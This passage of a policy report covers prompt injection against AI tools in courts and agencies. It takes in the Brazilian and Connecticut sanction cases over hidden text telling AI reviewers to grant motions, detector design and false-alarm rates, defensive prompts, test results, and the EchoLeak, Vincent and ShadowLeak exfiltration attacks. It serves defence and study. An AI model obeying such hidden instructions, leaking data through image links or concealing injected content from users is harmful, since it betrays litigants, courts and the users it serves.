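The Sousa figures come from PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). Estado de Minas reported most of the later cases in an article that also promotes a supplier's detection tool. Macia (2026) reported in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* that the lawyer in Zanin's case admitted the tactic and said "anguish" had driven him to it. Zanin denied using AI for his votes. Maia (2026) reported the second Supreme Court fine in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*. That fine arose from the prosecutions over the attacks of 8 January 2023.

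### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who represents himself, is suing a healthcare company in the Connecticut Superior Court, alleging privacy violations and discrimination, among other claims. In late July 2026 (26 July, according to Gizmodo's *Dude Reportedly Hides Prompt Injections in Legal Filing*), he filed a motion titled "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default", according to CyberPeace's *When the Filing Talks to the Machine*. Hidden text instructed any AI model reviewing the motion to agree with it. The law firm Alston & Bird reproduces a further passage in which Elliott sought to reverse the chief clerk's denial of an earlier motion. A second filing that day contained a shorter version, according to a passage of the decision reproduced in Security Affairs' *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions*.

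Judge Walter Spader ruled on 6 August. The passages Berman quotes in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* describe white, "tiny-point type" but don't give a size. The 3-point figure in some accounts comes from *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* by 404 Media, whose reporters downloaded the filings.

Accounts also differ on who found the text. 404 Media credits someone working for the court, while Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, credit Spader himself, reading on paper. In an earlier order requiring Elliott to explain himself, Spader wrote that the filings seemed to have extra white space and that "the Court", a phrase judges often use for themselves, had identified the text on close review. A summary on Mondaq, which cites pages of the decision, adds that he denied the motion after reading a printed copy.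 Spader is therefore more likely to have found the text, although the quoted passages do not settle the question. Either way, a person found it, because Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review or decide filings.

Spader does use AI for other work. He had Google's Gemini translate the Parauapebas ruling, which he cited for support. That ruling quotes the hidden instruction, so Gemini received it too. The instruction, to contest a petition superficially, was unlikely to spoil a translation, but any AI tool that reads a ruling quoting an injection in full also receives the injection.

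Elliott hid text again after Spader had warned him. On the morning of the hearing, he filed a document with a hidden greeting and a link to a YouTube video. Spader withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically, so Elliott must now file on paper, but the lawsuit continues. Elliott told 404 Media that faint grey text could survive on paper and enter the court's system through a scanner. OCR can indeed pick up print that a reader overlooks, but printing removes white text, zero-width characters and file properties.

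404 Media also uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT decided against Elliott. When the reporters asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed one and ignored it.

This was a single run with one model and one request. If runs are independent, one failure is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an instruction that works up to 95% of the time. Twenty failures in a row would lower that limit only to about 14%. The reporters did not describe testing a copy without the hidden text, and a weak motion could have lost anyway. They also asked for a decision, while a court would more often ask for a summary. ChatGPT's explanation is weak evidence, because a model's description of how it reached an answer may be wrong.

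### Why courts punish a failed attempt

Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one side approaches the judge without the other side's knowledge, leaving the other side unable to respond. He also imagined a party using an automated agent to contact a juror secretly during a trial. Spader wrote that Elliott could have addressed the court's possible use of AI in visible words, and that his choice to hide them was evidence of a malicious purpose.

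The comparison clearly explains the unfairness to the opponent, but it fits less well when no AI read the filing, because the message never reached its target. Spader treated the attempt as a wrong in itself, just as a concealed falsehood is improper even if the intended victim never reads it. The Parauapebas judge reached the same conclusion for a different reason. In his view, the offence was complete when the lawyers filed the document, with no need to prove harm.

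This rule makes practical sense because successful instructions are the hardest to notice. A court that demanded proof of an effect would mostly let off the people whose attacks worked. Harm can still affect the size of the penalty. Sagin reports that the Parauapebas judge considered the absence of harm when he set the fine at half the legal maximum.

Connecticut had no rule that specifically covered this conduct. Its court rules require people who use AI to verify its output, but Elliott had tampered with what an AI system would receive. Spader therefore relied on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. Bush and Gray add that Spader found the conduct incompatible with the good-faith certification that the rules attach to a filing.

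### The grounds in Brazilian law

CIJMG sets out three grounds, in rising order of gravity.

The mildest is bad-faith litigation under Article 80 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which covers altering the truth of the facts, using a case for an illegal purpose and acting recklessly. Sagin puts the maximum fine at 10% of the claim, plus compensation and the other side's legal fees. The illegal-purpose provision seems easiest to apply. An instruction to grant every request does not misstate a fact, although an instruction to leave out the opponent's arguments could distort the facts a judge receives.

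The second ground is an offence to the dignity of justice under Article 77, with a fine of up to 20%. CIJMG says the judge must first warn the person about the possible penalty, and suggests asking the party whether the petition contains hidden instructions. Spader similarly ordered Elliott to explain himself before the sanction. The Bahia ruling does not mention any such question to the lawyer, which could give him an argument on appeal.

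Article 77 also protects lawyers from these fines and leaves their discipline to the bar. The Parauapebas judge decided that this protection covers lawyers only when they are representing a client, and that sabotaging the court's systems is not representation. Sagin finds this legally sound, but it is still a trial judge's exception to a written rule. Courts have also been inconsistent in how they divide responsibility between lawyer and client. The Bahia panel spared the client, while the Superior Court of Justice fined a municipality for an appeal that its own attorney had signed.

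The most serious ground is procedural fraud, a crime under Article 347 of the Penal Code that carries three months to two years of detention. It applies to someone who artificially changes the state of a place, thing or person during a pending case to mislead a judge or expert. CIJMG argues that hidden text changes a document for that purpose. A defence lawyer might reply that a petition that opens a case, as in Parauapebas, was written before any case was pending, and that the text was meant to mislead software rather than a judge. CIJMG would answer the second point by saying that the software's output goes on to mislead the judge. Sagin describes criminal liability as contested, and no account of these cases reports a conviction.

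### Elliott's audit defence

Elliott told Spader that he had been auditing the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen. Some of his motions had come back with only the word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone had read them. He said that the shorter version in the second filing was a copying mistake and that the later messages were jokes, but Spader did not believe him.

The underlying complaint has some merit, because a litigant who receives a one-word order cannot tell how the court reached it. But Elliott's method could not have shown whether the court used AI. He told 404 Media that there were only two possible outcomes: either the court used no AI and nobody would discover the text, or an AI system would encounter it and confirm that it had processed the document.

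The first half proved wrong when a person found the text without any AI. The second half fails because an AI system can process an instruction without revealing it. In 404 Media's test, ChatGPT did not report the hidden text until the reporters asked. Elliott also could not have learned from a ruling on the motion whether the instruction had worked. A denial could have meant that the court used no AI or that its tool did not follow the instruction, while a grant could have meant that the instruction worked or that his argument persuaded the judge.

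The wording of the hidden text also counts against the idea that Elliott was auditing the court's use of AI. An auditor could have detected AI with a harmless request, such as asking for an unusual word in any summary. Elliott asked for agreement with his own motion, which would have harmed his opponent if it had worked. He also continued after the court had found the text, when a real audit would have ended. Asking the court openly would have been fairer and probably more informative, since Spader was willing to answer the question in his ruling.

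### Proving who inserted the text

Elliott admitted writing his hidden text. In other cases, the file may show only that the text is there, not who wrote it. The lawyer who signed the filing could have added it, but so could a colleague or a client who supplied a draft. Estado de Minas warns that templates from the internet can carry hidden commands into a lawyer's own petition. Exhibits add more possible authors. Spader mentioned that witness statements, expert reports and documents from an opponent could contain hidden text.

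Courts have mostly avoided deciding who wrote a hidden instruction by holding the person who signed the filing responsible. The Parauapebas judge reasoned that only a lawyer may draft the petition and that the client has neither the knowledge nor the access to do so. This reasonably supports a duty to check the filing, but it does not prove intent, which matters much more if prosecutors pursue criminal charges. CIJMG calls prompt injection inherently intentional, which is true of whoever wrote the instruction but may not be true of everyone who files a document containing it.

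In Moraes's case, the lawyer said he had not known about the text, but Moraes rejected that explanation. *Moraes multa advogado por comando oculto para influenciar IA do STF* (Bernardes, 2026) reports that the instruction was in the document's header and that the court's technical staff classified it as a possible attempt to bypass security or override other commands. Headers often come from templates, and this text did not ask for a result in the client's favour. These points don't clear the lawyer, but they make an innocent explanation more plausible than in the Bahia case, where the hidden text called for success in "this appeal".

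Comparing petitions can help show where hidden text came from. White text in many standardised petitions by one lawyer, as in São Paulo, is strong evidence that it came from that lawyer's office. The Parauapebas text contained a spelling mistake. If the same mistake appeared in petitions by unrelated lawyers, it would suggest a shared template. These comparisons depend on the original file. Sagin advises lawyers who suspect an attack to preserve that file without converting it and ask for an expert examination.

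CIJMG recommends a defensive prompt that could cut this inquiry short. The prompt instructs a judge's AI assistant to ignore any instructions in the case file and report them, then to draft a section condemning the party and setting the maximum fine. Drafting that section conflicts with CIJMG's advice to question the party first, and with its rule that judges must not let AI weigh evidence or decide the merits. It could also reward someone who planted text in an opponent's document. In Parauapebas, Galileu reported the technical facts and left any judgement about the lawyers' conduct to the judge, according to its developer.

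### What the known cases leave out

No court in these cases reported that hidden text had changed a decision. This does not show that such attacks fail, because a court learns of an attempt only when it is detected. An instruction that slants a summary without triggering an alert will probably never appear in a ruling.

The distortion could be large. Suppose lawyers file 100 hidden instructions in a year, 80 in white text and 20 in subtler forms, and the courts detect half of those in white text and none of the subtler ones. Court records will show 40 attempts, all crude and unsuccessful, even if some of the other 60 succeeded.

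Cases are concentrated in Brazil for a similar reason. Its courts use AI widely, and Galileu and the Supreme Court's security software check for hidden instructions. A court without such software depends on someone noticing a strange blank area, as in Connecticut. Brazilian lawyers may try the method more often, but this can't be determined from the number of rulings. The number of rulings will probably rise as more courts screen their filings, even if the number of attempts stays the same.

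A search of old filings would give a better estimate. Sagin notes that Codex, the national repository of Brazilian case data, held about 3.6 billion documents as plain text in 2023, and he expects any future audit to find hidden instructions there easily. This may be harder than he suggests, because plain text doesn't record which words were white. Auditors would have to search for text that resembles instructions to an AI, then open the original files to check whether it was hidden.

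## Screening documents and checking the model's output

A court has to accept filings from strangers, but it can control how its software prepares them for a language model and what happens to the model's answer. CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026) sets out a sequence of steps for this. Preferably, a separate system would carry out the early steps, so that the tool that writes summaries never handles the raw file.

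### Separating what a reader sees from what a file contains

Ordinary text extraction keeps the characters of a petition but drops their appearance. CNJ recommends that courts keep both wherever the technology allows. For each passage, the software would record the font size, colour, contrast with the background, position on the page, opacity and any object covering it, along with the document and page of origin. White letters on a white page would then be recorded as having no contrast, and a sentence placed beyond the edge of the page would have coordinates outside it.

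The software uses these details to divide the file in two. Text a person would normally see becomes the main material for summaries and searches. Tiny type, low-contrast text, hidden layers, comments, covered passages and unusual file properties go into a separate store. CNJ sets no thresholds, so each court has to choose its own. A minimum size of 8 points would catch 3-point type but would also set aside the footnotes in some honest petitions.

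The software keeps any passage it sets aside, notes the technical reason and the page, and lets a person inspect it. CIJMG instead suggested filters that remove hidden text and file properties. Removal would protect the model just as well, but a court that kept only the cleaned copy would have no evidence against the person who hid the text, and an innocent lawyer could not show that the text was harmless.

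CNJ also wants the court to certify the finding in the case file, so that the parties know about it. The certificate could list the document, the kind of content, what the AI system did with it, the time, and the versions of the model and its instructions. It records only what the system found, and the judge decides on any penalty.

### Why a court should not delete all invisible text

Some invisible text is legitimate, such as the text layer that OCR software adds to a scanned document. If a claimant files a scanned medical report, a program that deletes all invisible text would remove the whole text layer and leave only pictures of the pages. A tool that processes only text would then summarise the case as if the claimant had no medical evidence.

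A better method is to make an image of each page as a person would see it, run OCR on that image and compare the result with the existing text layer. In the hypothetical report, 870 words match. Another 12 are isolated misreadings, such as a drug name with one wrong letter. The last 18 form a sentence in the text layer of page 2 that doesn't appear in the page image. OCR errors tend to be scattered, so the software sets that sentence aside for review and passes the rest of the report to the model.

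| In the text layer | On the page image | Likely explanation | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Ordinary scanned text | Pass it to the model |
| Yes | No, one word at a time | Misreading by the older OCR | Use the fresh reading |
| Yes | No, a whole sentence | Hidden text | Set it aside and alert a person |
| No | Yes | A stamp, handwriting or a picture of text | Add the fresh reading and label it as OCR |

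Limited experimental evidence supports relying on page images. In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) put white text into PDFs and gave six language models screenshots of two of the files. None of the models detected the white text, but two files are a very small test.

The comparison produces many mismatches on poor scans and handwriting. Fresh OCR may also pick up faint grey print that a reader would overlook, so the contrast limits must apply to the image as well. File properties do not appear on the page and need a separate check.

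### Untrusted text and fixed answers

Text that passes these checks is still untrusted, because a litigant can write an instruction in plain view. CNJ therefore recommends that software enclose the case documents and label them as external data before they reach the model. These labels make a successful injection less likely but cannot rule it out. The software should also remove anything in the filing that imitates its labels.

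The model must then answer in a fixed format, which CNJ calls a response contract. A summary would contain only the main facts, the requests, the legal grounds, the relevant documents, the disputed points and any uncertainties, preferably with a page reference for each. A classification tool would give its suggested category, its confidence, the evidence it used and the alternatives. An ordinary program can reject an answer that lacks a field or cites a page that doesn't exist. Because the format leaves less room for free text, an injected instruction is less likely to work without leaving a sign that someone can check.

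Page references help a clerk verify what a summary includes, but are little help in finding what it leaves out. Software could partly solve this problem by listing the pages that no statement in the summary cites. For example, if the defendant's expert report is on pages 31 to 44 of a 60-page file and the summary cites none of those pages, the clerk would know to check them for omissions.

### What an output filter can catch

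A filter checks the model's answer for prohibited content before the user sees it. CNJ recommends a deterministic filter, which gives the same result for the same text. It applies fixed rules outside the model, so nothing written in a petition can change them. The filter would block or flag passwords, access keys, sealed information, sensitive personal data and passages from the court's internal instructions.

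It would also look for the language of a judicial decision, such as "julgo procedente" ("I rule in favour of the claim") or "defiro a tutela" ("I grant the interim relief"). A summary should not make rulings of its own, so a person should review any answer with such wording. The rule needs an exception for quotations, because a good summary of an appeal may quote the ruling under appeal.

CNJ calls output filters necessary but not sufficient, because they suit only one of two kinds of risk. A court can specify in advance that the output must not contain a password, but an answer manipulated to influence the judge may contain nothing forbidden. For example, a hidden instruction to play down the defence could make a summariser write "The defendant disputes the debt (page 28)" instead of "The defendant disputes the debt and produced receipts for R$40,000 (page 31)". The manipulated summary is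 accurate, has the right format and cites a real page. To reject it, the filter would have to determine which facts a fair summary needs, which is the task the court gave to the model.

A second AI model could look for such omissions. CNJ accepts models that score the risk of an answer, in addition to fixed rules, and CIJMG proposes "auditing AIs" that check the first model's work. However, attackers can target these models too. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of language models that evaluate other material. In one of those studies, inserting emoji into harmful text reduced the share that the safety model ShieldLM marked as unsafe from 71.9% to 3.5%. The average reduction across the models in that study was much smaller, about 12%.

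CNJ would introduce its safeguards in a slightly awkward order. Basic output controls belong to the first level, while safe extraction, separation of suspicious text and structured answers belong to the second. A court that had completed only the first level could block a leaked password but would still pass white text to its model.

### When 99 of every 100 alerts are false

A detector that sounds very accurate can be wrong in nearly all of its alerts if attacks are rare. Suppose courts receive a million filings, of which 100 contain hostile instructions. A detector catches 99% of the hostile filings and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 honest ones. It raises 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about 99% of its alerts are false.

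The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Per million filings | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hostile, 99% caught, 1% false alarms | 99 | 9,999 | 99% |
| 100 hostile, all caught, 1% false alarms | 100 | 9,999 | 99% |
| 100 hostile, 99% caught, 0.01% false alarms | 99 | 100 | 50% |
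| 10,000 hostile, 99% caught, 1% false alarms | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on the detector's false-alarm rate and hardly at all on whether it catches the last few hostile filings. A court buying a detector should therefore ask for its false-alarm rate on ordinary filings, as well as the share of attacks it catches. A detector will score far better in a laboratory test where half of the documents are hostile than in daily use, where few are.

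Checking the 10,098 alerts in the first row at ten minutes each would take 1,683 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A national court system could staff that. The greater danger is that a reviewer who finds nothing in 99 alerts will barely look at the next one.

Comparing each flagged filing's text layer with its page image can reduce the number of false alerts. If only 1% of the falsely flagged filings also fail this second check, about 100 false alerts remain. This works only if the two checks produce false alerts for different reasons, and a badly scanned filing might fail both.

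A person should confirm each alert before a court issues the certificate that CNJ recommends. With these figures, certifying every alert automatically would put a record of suspected manipulation in the files of 9,999 honest filers.

### Defensive prompts

Many Brazilian judges use AI tools that they pay for themselves. They cannot change how those tools process documents, but they can start a session with a defensive prompt, such as CIJMG's short text telling the model to ignore instructions in the case file. The Tribunal Regional Federal da 5ª Região (TRF5), a federal appeal court in north-eastern Brazil, produced a much longer prompt, known by its Portuguese initials as PSPIJ, with eleven rules. The Tribunal de Justiça do Acre adopted PSPIJ in July 2026 and reprinted it in full.

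Under the PSPIJ, only the user's direct messages count as instructions. The model must identify each document, search it for signs of prompt injection and grade what it finds. Other rules restrict legal citations, protect personal data and forbid the model to follow instructions in a document to reveal or suspend the protocol. The model then compares its answer with the user's request and rereads it as an outside auditor would. It must present all its work as a draft for a person to review, and ask for clarification when an instruction is unclear. If it finds a serious sign of injection, it withholds the draft until the user confirms with a set phrase.

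The PSPIJ is free and works with any assistant, and its instruction to report suspicious passages could alert a judge to text they would otherwise miss. But a defensive prompt reaches the model through the same channel as the attack, so the model still has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the attack. The preparation system that CNJ recommends avoids this weakness by removing white text before the model receives the document.

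The PSPIJ also depends on the text the assistant extracts from a file, usually without its colour, so the model can react only to the wording. Its stated limitations include hidden layers that the extraction misses, false alarms, and attackers who adapt. The protocol advises users to test it locally before relying on it.

Legal language will probably cause many false alarms. The PSPIJ's most serious category includes instructions to decide in a particular way, but every petition asks for a particular decision. A person can usually tell a request to a judge from an order to a machine, but the hidden sentence in the Bahia appeal asked the court to grant every request, which is almost what an ordinary appeal asks for. A model might also withhold its draft in any case about prompt injection, because the file would quote the injected instruction.

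The self-checks offer less protection than they appear to, because if a hidden instruction has influenced the model's answer, the same model has to check for that influence with the instruction still in its input. CIJMG's prompt has a similar problem. It asks the model to state whether it followed the injected command, and a false "no" would reassure the judge.

CIJMG's prompt also has the model draft the sanction, including referrals to the bar and prosecutors, so a false positive leads to a draft accusation. With the detector in the first row of the table, about 99 of every 100 such drafts would accuse someone who had done nothing wrong. The prompt also requires the names and tax numbers of the people who inserted the text, but the model can copy only the filers' details from the petition.

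The two Brazilian recommendations can conflict, because CNJ wants filters to stop a summariser from producing anything that resembles a ruling, while CIJMG recommends prompting for that kind of text. It would be safer to prompt only for the suspicious passage and its location. The judge could then examine the original file and decide whether to question the lawyer.

### How often injections work in tests

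Guo and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with hidden text in PDFs. The questions were sums such as 1 + 2, so a wrong answer almost certainly came from the injected text. Some files had an instruction at the top, in white or black text, to skip the question and give a particular answer. Other files had no such instruction.

The table gives the results for a multiple-choice question with five misleading instructions. For three of the models, the researchers repeated the test with a short defensive prompt.

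| Model | Followed white text | Followed black text | Followed either, with the defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Not tested |
| o3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Not tested |

Black text misled more models than white text. Some of the services may never have passed the white text to the model, but the researchers did not test this. A court that removes only hidden text would therefore remain exposed to the more effective version of the attack.

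The defensive prompt told the models to ignore instructions that would lead to wrong answers. It worked well here, although in a true-or-false test Gemini 2.5 Flash still followed both misleading instructions in black text. A wrong answer is easy to identify in a sum, but a summary can be slanted without containing one.

Guo and colleagues' results are also too few and too uneven to yield a reliable success rate. In a test with two questions, they recorded DeepSeek-V3 as answering "Z", which was not among the options, even when the file contained no injected text. In the other versions of that file, the injected line was an instruction to answer "Z", so this looks like a recording error or a mix-up of files.

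The leading newer models do much better against a simple attack. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers to a question, using 769 pairs from two standard tests. He added a note addressed to the evaluator at the end of the worse answer and counted how many correct choices each model reversed. He gave every model a defensive prompt to treat the answers as data and ignore any instructions inside them.

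The note reversed 0.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's correct choices and 1.1% of GPT-5.6's when both models could reason before answering. When GPT-5.6 could not reason first, the note reversed 2.3%. It reversed 77.3% of the correct choices of Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. A defensive prompt that looks reliable with one model may therefore be nearly useless with another. This is particularly relevant to courts that run small models on their own computers to protect confidential files.

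Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, which choose between fixed options and give probabilities instead of writing text. A court might use one to sort petitions cheaply. The note reversed at most 4.7% of correct choices in each of five models, and between 16.7% and 49.0% in each of the other nine. On ordinary comparisons, the most vulnerable model, Mercury-Decide, was about as accurate as GPT-5.6 without reasoning, so a model's accuracy on honest documents doesn't reliably indicate how well it resists documents written to manipulate it.

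A low reversal rate may mean that the model ignored the note, or that it counted the note against the answer that carried it. The figures cannot show which, because the note was always attached to the worse answer. In court, a model that penalised suspicious text could harm a client whose lawyer had used a contaminated template, even if the client had the better case. A court can test for this by adding the same note to the stronger side's document and checking whether the summary becomes less favourable to that side.

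### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Subramanian used a fixed note, but a determined attacker would revise the text until it worked. In one study that Al Masoud and colleagues review, researchers wrote injected text with an optimisation method and succeeded in 89% to 99% of attempts. Two common detection methods missed at least 70% of these attacks.

Another study in the review, by Maloyan and Namiot, tested several attacks on five models. The average success rate was 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and 50% to 68% against open models, which anyone can download. Attackers got past individual defences 32% to 67% of the time. A committee of seven models with different designs worked best, reducing the success rate to between 10% and 19%. Using a committee would multiply the cost of each summary, and would be easier for choosing between options than for producing free text.

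GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were much easier to manipulate than the recent GPT and Claude models that Subramanian tested, but the attacks on them were also stronger, so the two sets of figures do not show how much of the difference comes from better models. A court should not treat 0.4% as the success rate of an attacker who has practised.

Unlike researchers, litigants normally do not see the court's summary, so they cannot learn directly which wording worked. But they can practise on the same commercial assistant, with the published PSPIJ pasted in. They could also practise on an open model, since Al Masoud and colleagues reported that attacks that worked on one open model worked on another in 50% to 63% of cases.

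Large numbers of filings help attackers too. If an instruction works only once in 100 attempts, a firm that puts it in 300 petitions can expect about three successes. But the court also gets 300 chances to find the text, and it could expose the whole campaign by keeping suspicious passages and comparing them across cases.

The instructions that a court's software gives a model can also affect how well the model resists attacks. In another study from the same review, changing the template that told a model how to evaluate shifted its resistance by up to 40 percentage points, so a court should repeat its tests whenever it rewrites its instructions, even if the model stays the same.

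### Visible text that no filter can call hidden

Some manipulation works without hidden text or instructions. In *Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges*, Liu (2026) asked a decision model called Jev to mark answers to 200 questions it had not been tested on before. Each answer gave the correct number, then a few random letters, then a wrong final answer, so Jev should have rejected it. When Liu added a colon after the letters, the share of wrong answers that Jev accepted rose from 1.0% to 26.0%.

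This happened only when the software put the parts of the request in alphabetical order. In the original order, Jev rejected every wrong answer, with or without the colon. Jev passed basic accuracy checks in both orders, so a court that ran only those checks would have missed the weakness. The language model GPT-6 Sol accepted none of the wrong answers in the responses that Liu received.

The experiment is artificial because the attacker had to know the correct answer and include it. Still, a screening system would find only an ordinary punctuation mark in such a document, with no hidden text or command.

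Length and presentation may matter more in practice. In one of Subramanian's tests, GPT-5.6 without reasoning was 11.3 percentage points less accurate when the worse answer was the more elaborate one than when the better answer was. For most of the decision models, accuracy fell by between 15.0 and 33.1 points. A party that can afford a longer and better formatted petition might therefore gain an advantage with a court's model without breaking any rule.

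A court cannot filter persuasive writing out of petitions, because petitions exist to persuade. It could ban visible instructions to AI systems and use a detector to look for them. But a well-placed heading, a repeated claim or a ready-made summary of the party's own case is normal advocacy, even if the lawyer chose it after testing what a model would copy.

The court can limit the effect by having the model summarise each side separately, in the same format and at about the same length. It can also run the summary twice with the documents in a different order. In Subramanian's comparisons, swapping the two answers changed 7.7% to 12.9% of the strongest decision models' choices and 38.6% of the weakest model's. If a disputed point appears in only one version of the summary, a clerk should read the original pages. If the same wording slants both versions, the comparison will show no difference.

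## Limiting what an AI assistant can read and do

Some hostile text will get past any screening, so a court or agency also has to limit the damage that text can do. A successful prompt injection against a language model that can only write summaries produces a bad summary. If the office has connected the model to email, case files and the web, the same injection can make it leak a file or take an action that nobody authorised.

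FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, explains in *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals* that prompt injection misuses access an organisation has already given its AI assistant.

### Three abilities that are dangerous together

An AI assistant can leak confidential data to an outsider if it reads untrusted content, has access to confidential data and can send data out. Suppose a clerk's assistant can open petitions, search sealed files and send email. An instruction hidden in a petition could make it search the sealed files and email what it finds to the petition's author. Removing any one of these three abilities would prevent this leak.

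An assistant can take an unauthorised action even if it has no access to confidential information. For example, an assistant that processes claim forms and can approve payments could approve a fraudulent payment.

Courts and benefits offices can rarely remove the untrusted content, but they have more control over what else the assistant can reach and do.

### EchoLeak, 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching a user's email and the internal documents the user is allowed to open. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim discovered EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker make Copilot leak this data by sending a single email. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public information.

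The email looked like ordinary business correspondence, so Microsoft's injection detector didn't block it. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with the internal documents. As the email instructed, Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then requested the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server. The attacker had also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

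Copilot could not send email by itself, so a ban on sending would not have prevented the leak. Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links from answers, but it missed links written in one particular way. The software also loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other web pages on request.

Aim reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published the research on 11 June, and customers did not have to install anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

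The repair closed one route, but similar leaks appeared before and after it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, that worked only if the user clicked a link. The Hacker News (2026) reported one-click flaws in Copilot Personal, the consumer product, that could expose data from connected apps. Researchers told Microsoft about them in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches in August 2026. An agency that relies on its supplier's repairs may therefore be exposed for months without knowing it.

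### Vincent, December 2025

Vincent is a legal research assistant made by vLex, which the legal software company Clio bought for $1 billion in late 2025. PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* describes how a document uploaded to Vincent could put a fake login page on the user's screen. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors suppliers' AI products.

PromptArmor's researchers hid a fake witness quotation in white text at the end of a document. The quotation contained web page code. When a user asked Vincent to list the direct quotations, Vincent copied this one with the rest, and the user's browser ran the code as part of Vincent's page. The code then covered the chat with a copy of the vLex login screen, which sent any password typed into it to the attacker.

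The attack only needed Vincent to supply the quotations the user had asked for, not to obey a command, so a detector that looks for instructions to an AI could easily have missed the malicious text. The flaw was in the page that displayed the answer. If it had shown the answer as plain text, the user would have seen only an odd line of code.

The researchers also ran scripts in the user's browser, and a script saved in a chat would run again each time someone opened that chat. One script displayed the session cookies that keep a user logged in. PromptArmor lists session theft and leaks without a click only as further attacks someone could have attempted, although according to an article on Mondaq, the research showed that both were possible. PromptArmor reported no way to run code on vLex's servers or reach other customers' data.

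vLex fixed the flaws before PromptArmor published them. PromptArmor also advised customers to restrict who can see collections of untrusted documents and to ban uploads from unverified internet sources. A court could follow the advice on visibility, but it can't refuse a filing because a stranger wrote it.

### Public users and reported harm

Public bodies use both kinds of product. The UK government gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in a trial in late 2024. According to the Mondaq article, the more than 200,000 organisations on vLex's platform include governments, but the article does not name them.

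Microsoft reported no known use of EchoLeak against customers, and PromptArmor's account of Vincent mentions no victims, but such leaks may leave little trace. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, in which an email with hidden text could make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send data from a connected Gmail inbox to an attacker. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's security logs might not record it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

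### What each restriction costs

**Read-only access** lets an assistant look things up but not change a record, send a message or run a program. Staff have to copy its work into other systems. The restriction prevents most unauthorised acts but not every leak, since the EchoLeak attack needed only the assistant's answer to appear on a screen.

Restricting the assistant to **one case per session** limits a leak to the open file, but a clerk can then no longer ask whether an expert witness gave a different opinion in another case. The assistant must also start each session without memory of earlier ones, because injected text can survive in a memory or database. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes a demonstration called Morris II, in which a malicious email entered an email assistant's database. The assistant then wrote new emails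 containing both sensitive information and the malicious text.

**Removing outside links and images** closes the route that EchoLeak used. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon fixed a similar leak in its business assistant by no longer displaying links. Without links, readers can't click through to a statute or judgment, although ordinary software could add links to the court's own legal database. A list of approved websites is more convenient but riskier. Help Net Security describes another demonstration in which a coding assistant sent access keys to an outside service that its default settings had approved.

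**Human approval** means that an assistant prepares an action and a person confirms it before it takes effect. If a caseworker had to approve 200 actions a day at one minute each, the checks would take more than three hours, and the caseworker would probably start approving without looking. An office should therefore reserve approval for actions that are hard to reverse, such as making a payment or sending a letter to an outsider. Ordinary software, rather than the assistant, should show the approver the exact recipient, amount and text, because a manipulated model could describe a harmful action as routine.

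### Keeping the reader away from the controls

An office can also split the assistant so that the component that reads untrusted content cannot take actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states that once an assistant has taken in untrusted content, that content must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. This restriction limits the assistant to certain tasks. According to the paper, general-purpose assistants built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees.

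CaMeL, a 2025 design, uses two language models. Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant to find the hearing date in a tribunal's letter and send that date to the claimant's representative.

1. The planning model receives only the caseworker's request. It writes a short program that opens the letter, obtains the date, looks up the representative's address in the case record and sends the date there.
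2. The reading model receives the letter and returns the date. It has no access to email or any other tool.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of which values came from untrusted content.

A hidden instruction in the letter to forward the whole file cannot add that step to the program. A hidden instruction could still make the reading model return the wrong date, or influence a choice the program already contains. For example, if the caseworker asks the assistant to approve travel expenses when the receipt is valid, a hidden instruction only has to make the reading model return "valid".

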